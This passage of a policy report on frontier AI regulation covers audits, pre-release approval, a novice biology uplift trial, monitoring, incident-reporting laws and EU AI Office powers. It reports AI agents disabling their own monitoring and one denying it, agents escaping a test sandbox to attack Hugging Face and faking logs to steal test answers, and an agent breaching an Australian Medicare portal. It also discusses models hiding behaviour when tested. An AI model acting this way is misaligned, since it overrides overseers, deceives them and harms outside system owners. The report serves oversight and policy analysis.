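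The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence. One paid contract presumably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but earning most of its income from one developer almost certainly would. Tests by government bodies avoid this problem but raise questions about access and legal powers.

### Audits in the United States

California's law has a milder version of this requirement. According to Brookings, a Washington research institution, safety frameworks there must include independent assessments. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of whether the developer has followed the law. A version of New York's RAISE bill that was in committee included regular third-party audits, according to AEI, a free-market research institute.

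Illinois requires audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, examines the developer's internal controls, identifies serious departures and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

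The audits check companies against standards the companies wrote themselves, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. For example, if a developer promised to have three virologists question its model for an afternoon, it would pass once an auditor confirmed that they had done so, even if an afternoon was too short for an adequate test.

Bullock calls the Illinois provisions well designed but doubts that they will work in practice. The company pays the auditor, so auditors may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The act forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still hope that the client will hire it again. The act also does not give a state agency explicit power to write detailed rules defining competence and good auditing.

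The consequences of a bad audit are also modest. According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the audit duty covers, with just over $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Publicity may be the bigger threat. Cooley warns that opponents could use an audit report in court and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to the audit process. The advice is sensible, but fear of lawsuits gives a company another reason to prefer a mild report.

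A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would address several of these weaknesses. The testing body CAISI would license auditors, write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest, and revoke the licences of bad ones. Auditors would examine whether a developer's precautions are adequate and whether it has kept its promises. But Bullock notes that the draft is unclear about what happens if the precautions are inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company that refused to hire an auditor, but perhaps not one that ignored the auditor's advice.

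Federal policy currently relies on promises. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the September 2026 accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards for safety controls have to be in place, so the auditors may have little to check the companies against for the first few weeks. Stan reports that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

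### Approval before sale

A stricter law would make developers wait for permission, as drug companies must in the United States. Before selling a new drug, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration, with evidence from trials in people, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Under the Code, however, a developer that honestly considers its model acceptable can release it without waiting for officials to respond.

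According to Bullock, senior officials in the Trump administration considered a licensing system of this kind for frontier models in 2026. On 12 June the government used existing export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and criticises the government for improvising it under powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process. The episode shows that a government without a licensing law may still stop a release, and do so less predictably than it would with one, though it doesn't show that licensing is a good idea.

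New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Developers would have made the initial judgment themselves, without needing an official's approval. New York later aligned its law with California's, which has no such ban.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A report that arrives on or after the day of release comes too late. Prior approval would also ease some of the competitive pressure on companies, because no developer could gain an advantage by skipping the tests.

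On the other hand, developers change their models and the software around them every few weeks, and an agency would have to decide which changes need a new application. It would also have to hire experts whom developers can pay far more. Approval before sale wouldn't cover a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

The greatest difficulty is that regulators have no standard test for whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, whereas a drug trial can count recoveries and side effects among patients with a known disease. Without a standard test, an agency would block most useful models if it refused any whose safety was uncertain, and would approve nearly every model if it refused only those proven dangerous. A fixed waiting period between the report and the release, during which the agency could object, might be a reasonable compromise while the tests improve.

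### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to what such an agency would want than most evaluations do. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

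The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

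The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The P-value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

The details suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead in 21 of 22 separate steps of the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent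 range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

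For a developer with a tier boundary at a factor of two, the best estimate of 1.42 is below the boundary, but the range extends well above it. Under the Code's safety margin, the developer should prepare as if the model might have reached the tier. An agency that required proof of danger before refusing a model would have approved this one.

The trial also suggests that high scores on written tests can be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. Leading models had outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, yet they made little measurable difference in the trial. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, an explanation that Hong and colleagues offer but did not test. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills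 better by watching. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

Experts overestimated the completion rates, particularly for the group with AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, while a separate group of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The forecasts that the Code requires may also be too high, or too low if models improve faster than expected.

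### What tests miss

Tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The testers may have chosen the wrong questions, given up too soon or forgotten a tool that a determined user would add. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a success. A hacker can see immediately whether an attack worked, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not recognise a correct answer among 20. For a fair test, testers therefore need to make many attempts when measuring hacking ability, and to recruit novices when measuring how much a model helps them.

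Results also go out of date. During the eight-week trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, which participants could then use. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and both companies have since released several more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models can do, particularly when the models have better tools. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

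A trial of this length wouldn't fit into the 20 business days that the Code suggests for an evaluation, so developers will rely mostly on quicker tests, which are less like the real world. They could use occasional long trials to check whether the quick tests predict real-world results. The trial gives some reason to doubt that high scores on biology questions mean much for beginners, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for trained scientists.

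Another source of error is that companies in both Europe and Illinois pick their own evaluators or auditors, and they're likely to favour those who are easy to work with. Industry funding doesn't necessarily make a test unreliable, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers had registered their main measure before the participants started and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so a disappointed funder could not easily have had either changed. Regulators could require the same of evaluators chosen by developers.

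Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately performs badly will look less capable than it is. The Code's definition of deception covers both, and its signatories must use the best available techniques to reduce the risk. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning where it is available, or examine its internal calculations, but none of these methods is fully reliable. Dangerous behaviour in a test is still strong evidence because the model could have hidden it, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have known it was being tested.

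## Ongoing monitoring and incident reporting

A pre-release test covers one version of a model with one set of tools. Developers then update the model, and customers connect it to email accounts, payment systems and databases that the testers never saw. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) broke into an Australian government website after someone asked it to research medical spending. A tester looking for dangerous hacking would probably not have started with that request.

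Even if nothing changes after release, tests miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. A developer that runs 10,000 test requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.999999^10,000). If the public then sends 100 million requests a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of systemic-risk models to keep gathering evidence after release. If a developer plans a change that could undermine its earlier safety case, such as giving the model new tools, it must repeat the assessment and update its model report before the change reaches customers. Even without such a change, it must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. The American state laws require large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they will identify and respond to critical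 incidents, but let them choose the method.

### Watching how people use a model

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can check every request, usually with classifiers, which are smaller models that look for signs of misuse. Suppose 100 of a day's 100 million conversations are real attempts to make a biological weapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would raise 95 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The developer therefore needs a slower, more accurate check of the flagged conversations before a person reads them.

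Careful attackers split a task into harmless-looking questions and spread them across several accounts. To catch them, the developer has to store conversations and look for patterns over weeks, such as many new accounts that share a payment card and ask about the same software flaw.

Misuse classifiers detect only the problems they were built to detect. If a model confuses patients who have two family names and leaves an allergy out of a summary, no misuse classifier will flag the error. The developer will learn of the fault only if the hospital complains and somebody at the developer recognizes that the complaint is about the model. The Code suggests several ways to learn of such faults, including user feedback, rewards for people who find them, police and media reports, and discussions on public forums.

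Outside researchers are another source of information. Developers that sign the Code must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, and must not take legal action against good-faith research. Without that promise, a developer could sue a researcher for breaking its terms of service by getting past a model's safeguards.

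### Privacy and published weights

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and European data protection law lets companies keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Many businesses also want contracts that bar the developer from storing anything. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to ask for this. However, a developer that deletes every conversation immediately can block single dangerous requests but will miss a pattern that develops over a month.

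The Code encourages logging methods that protect privacy. In 2024 Anthropic described one such system, Clio, which summarises conversations, groups them by topic and shows staff only groups large enough to hide individuals. Clio is a good way to find out that thousands of people use a model for medical advice, but a poor way to find the one user who is trying to grow a virus, because it doesn't show groups that small. For severe risks, developers probably need staff to read some conversations, so the practical questions are how few they can read, who reads them and how soon the company deletes the rest.

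Developers that publish their models' weights cannot check users' conversations. They can count downloads, look at modified versions that people share, and read reports by security researchers who find the model inside malicious software. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor use on its own servers, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. The duty to report is therefore weak, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. California's portal, which accepts reports from the public as well as from companies, is most useful for these models.

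### What developers must report

The legal definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines do.

| Rule | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
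| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | Signatories with such models | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
| California | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
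| New York | Largely as in California | All frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Much the same four categories | All frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The reporting periods also start at different times. In Illinois, as Levi and colleagues explain, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under the Code, the period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident. If engineers see suspicious logs on Monday but don't confirm the cause until Friday, the Illinois report might be due on Thursday. The early deadline gives officials a chance to limit the damage, but the first report they receive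 will often be partly wrong.

In urgent cases, a Californian developer must warn law enforcement or another authority that can act, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In ordinary cases, the report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by the online law library Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use of a model was involved. Signatories to the Code must report much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the likely cause and their response. They must also send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

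New York's incident reporting rules may become simpler for developers if Congress acts. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, the new state office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. Until then, a developer with one serious incident may have to file reports in three states with different deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days.

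### Models used only inside the company

Developers let their own staff use new models before selling them to customers, often with fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. An error during this internal use may affect the next model, because AI now writes much of the code used to train it.

In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes these summaries as quarterly. They cover only the assessments a developer has made. In Illinois, large developers must cover internal use in their published frameworks, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It remains unclear how far the EU's duties cover a model that never reaches the market.

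Deception is the Californian definition that fits internal use best, and the only one of the four that does not require anyone to be harmed. In October 2026, OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of them then falsely denied it. This happened during ordinary work, not a test of deception, so two parts of the definition seem to be met. The remaining part requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said that the cause might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A company in that position can honestly conclude either that this requirement is met or that it is not, and the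 company makes the first decision about whether to file a report.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about incidents that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who warn of catastrophic risks, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that employers must tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels. The act's special protection covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees an alarming log may not be covered.

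That engineer has some protection under California's general employment law, which covers employees who report a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the duties in SB 53 are binding, so a developer that breaks them violates state law, and employees can report it as a violation. But an employee who reports an incident below the legal threshold may not be reporting a violation, and so may not be covered. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might help an employee who can show that the company's public account was untrue.

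The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and staff can contact the AI Office directly through the Commission's secure tool. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and former employees. It doesn't solve the threshold problem either, but the EU defines serious incidents more broadly, so more of what an employee might see would count as a breach if the company didn't report it.

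### The attack on Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into a message board and later used a previously unknown flaw in the tool to get online. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to the test.

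The attack lasted about two and a half days. It began when a malicious dataset caused Hugging Face's own software to run the agents' code, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers. They gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

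The authorities first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May and later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

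SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below the law's threshold of $1 billion. The law's deception category comes closest to covering the attack, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The statute excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. The state would still have had to find that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fact that 700 agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for could support that finding, but the office evidently did not think the definition covered the attack.

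The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and their similar definitions would probably have led to the same answer, though with a shorter deadline. The EU Code fits the incidents better because it lists cyberattacks and requires no injury. But one of the models was still unreleased, the AI Office could not enforce the model duties until August, and its jurisdiction over the incidents is in dispute. The Office has since requested information about them.

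California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. He argued that the company had misled the public about its safety practices and put people in danger. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has been open about it since July.

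The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. However, a court could count violations in other ways, and the state also seeks any profits from the alleged conduct. A court order to change the company's testing would matter more, and Bonta can ask for one without showing that anyone missed a filing deadline. But a lawsuit four months after the attack does not replace an early report.

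The public account of the attack also depended on OpenAI's consent. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated it, but OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report was therefore much better able to explain what the agents did than why the company had not stopped them.

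### The Australian Medicare portal

The agent researching medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

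OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after 12 August. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff opened the message about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

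Australia had no incident law for AI developers, although its government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. California's definition of an incident did not cover the breach, because the breach caused no injury and no catastrophe. If the definition had covered it, and if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. A 72-hour rule would have made it due on 15 August.

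Even a prompt report might not have reached the owner of the computer that the model broke into. In California, it would have gone to a state office in Sacramento, which may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains for most of these recipients. SB 53 does not require anyone to notify the owner, which is a serious omission for cyberattacks because the owner is the one who can fix the vulnerability. Services Australia was evidently also slow to handle its mail, so a developer that discovers an intrusion into a government system should call a named official instead of using the public inbox.

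### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to the company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers might have installed it. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

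These incidents look less alarming than the attack on Hugging Face in one respect, because Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake, whereas the agents at OpenAI had found their own way out. The difference might not matter much to the owners of the affected systems, but it matters under California's law, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, which makes the deception category hard to apply.

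The public learned of the incidents through Anthropic's disclosures, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover them or similar ones at Meta. The law also did not cover a May case, revealed by Reuters, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic published its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. Voluntary disclosure evidently works better once a competitor has disclosed first, and it doesn't reliably show how many incidents occurred before July.

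### Lessons from aviation and medicine

A California panel's 2025 report on frontier AI shaped much of SB 53. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to the systems used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Reporting systems in aviation and medicine cover events that SB 53 leaves out. American aircraft operators must immediately report certain dangerous events, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely. Medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Pilots can also report smaller errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, which shares the lessons without identifying the pilots.

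Under rules like these, developers would report agents that escape from a test environment or break into somebody else's computer, regardless of the damage. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, came closer to this because it counted some cases of a model acting on its own as incidents if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

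The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not supposed to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is fair, since reports of every stolen password would make the serious cases hard to find. But a state office could handle reports of 80 losses of control at one large company, at least for now, and a legislature could require reports only when a model gets out of its test environment or enters a system without the owner's permission. Such events are also easier to recognise than a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

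Drafting even a narrow definition takes time. In its comments on a proposal for federal AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites the 2022 US law on cyber incidents at power stations, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Four years later, the law still lacked a settled definition of what companies had to report.

California's reports are much less public than the registry that the panel suggested. They are exempt from requests under the state's public records law. CalMatters (2025) explains that the governor and members of the legislature can see them, but perhaps without details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual report with anonymised information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, argues that California still has to ensure that the government gets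 enough information about serious incidents. If the definition stays as it is, the first annual report could contain none of the previous year's well-known AI break-ins.

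## The European AI Office and its powers

Besides receiving reports from developers, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can then order changes or fine the developer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The American state offices that receive incident reports have to work mostly with what developers send them.

### Structure and staff

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. It belongs to the department for digital policy, under Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, and the Commission decides on fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that this avoids a weakness of European data protection law, which authorities in 27 countries enforce unevenly. The drawback is that the commissioners who decide whether to fine an American developer also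 have to negotiate with Washington about trade.

The Office has six units and two advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Two of the units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the supervision. The others support research, robotics, health projects and the adoption of AI by European companies. The Office therefore promotes an industry it also supervises. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the commission had the same two roles. The conflict is probably milder for the Office, since most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American.

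*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit. A month earlier, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for enforcement in the 2027 EU budget, where the Office has to compete for funding with everything else the EU pays for. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay an annual fee towards their own supervision. A similar fee for AI developers would make the Office's staffing easier to plan.

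Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in the summer of 2026. He supports its work on testing and evaluating models.

### The Scientific Panel

Most of the Office's outside expertise comes from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Abate, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Most members work at universities, and no country has more than three. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel.

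The panel's main instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the criteria for systemic risk. For example, the panel might warn the Office about a model that is below the computation threshold but has learned dangerous abilities from a larger one. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the members must approve an alert, which must state the relevant facts and reasons. An alert gives the Commission grounds to request documents or changes, evaluate the model, and designate it as a systemic-risk model. The panel can also seek information from a developer if a third of its members support the request.

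An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. Panel members also have other jobs and no automatic access to companies' systems, so their warnings will depend largely on published research and what the Office shares with them. The members may be more useful as advisers. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers had inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported.

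### From an informal question to an evaluation

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices no substantial help with biological weapons. After the release, an employee tells the Office through its whistleblower tool that the testers used only the version that refuses dangerous requests.

The Office would probably begin with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal discussion of the problem between its staff and the developer's. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". They began in the year before the Office could enforce anything. They suit honest misunderstandings because the developer can fix a bad test without hiring lawyers. But the public learns nothing from them, and a company that wants to delay can give vague answers for a long time.

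The next step is a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. In the example, the Office would ask for the test records and the exact version of the model tested. The Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers, even if the tests were adequate.

The Office can test a model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the conditions. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance if the developer's information is insufficient. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.

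*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access a developer must give the European Commission. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also set a minimum speed for this access, so that a developer cannot comply with a connection so slow that the tests would take months. To keep the test questions secret, it can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests.

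The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either from the Scientific Panel or through an open call. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible but awkward in a small field. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts with such ties, and a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Developers can also object to an expert.

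### Orders, withdrawal and fines

If the tests show that the model does help novices, the Commission can use Article 93, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. It can order the developer to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article's separate power to order compliance covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and companies' representatives in the EU. Slightly oddly, it leaves out the duties on systemic risk in Article 55. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can order better safeguards, though the article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model.

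The Office may first hold a structured dialogue, which is more formal than a compliance dialogue. If the developer offers to strengthen its safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. Most cases will probably end this way, because both sides avoid years in court. A binding promise is only useful if it is specific, such as one to repeat, by a certain date, the biological tests with the safeguards removed.

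In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This power could matter more than any fine, since a dangerous model can do harm while a formal case is under way. But the power comes from the implementing regulation, and the Act mainly authorised the Commission to set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. If the Commission stopped a release, the developer would probably argue in court that the regulation exceeded that authority.

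Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers who broke the Act's rules, mishandled a request for information, ignored a measure under Article 93 or refused access to a model. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. To impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full case file under a duty of confidentiality. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

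The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, and Christoph puts the figure for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds, although Christoph mentions a lower one of 1 percent for companies that withhold information or access. A lower maximum would give a developer with something to hide a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

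The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years, so a small office can take cases one after another without running out of time for the later ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the rules for some models. This delay matters little for leading developers, which often replace their best models, but many companies still build products on older open models.

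### What signing the Code changes

Developers that sign the Code of Practice get a recognised way to show compliance. According to Christoph, the Commission also promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. The Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

The Commission can still investigate a developer that has signed the Code of Practice. A breach of the Code does not automatically lead to a fine, because the grounds for fines in Article 101 concern the AI Act. If a signatory sent its model report a week late, the Commission would have to show that the delay broke a legal duty. The missed deadline would be useful evidence, though, because the company had accepted it as a way to comply with the Act.

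Christoph thinks Meta, the most prominent company that hasn't signed the Code, might sign if the Office visibly treated signatories better. Better treatment would be a reasonable reward for companies whose documentation is easier to check, but whether a company has signed is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The models that broke into other organisations' systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both signatories.

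### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as the title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

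On 1 September the Commission announced that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not name them. A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. On copyright, an official can compare a training summary with the Commission's template in an afternoon, but on safety, the official needs much more evidence to judge whether a company could contain its own model.

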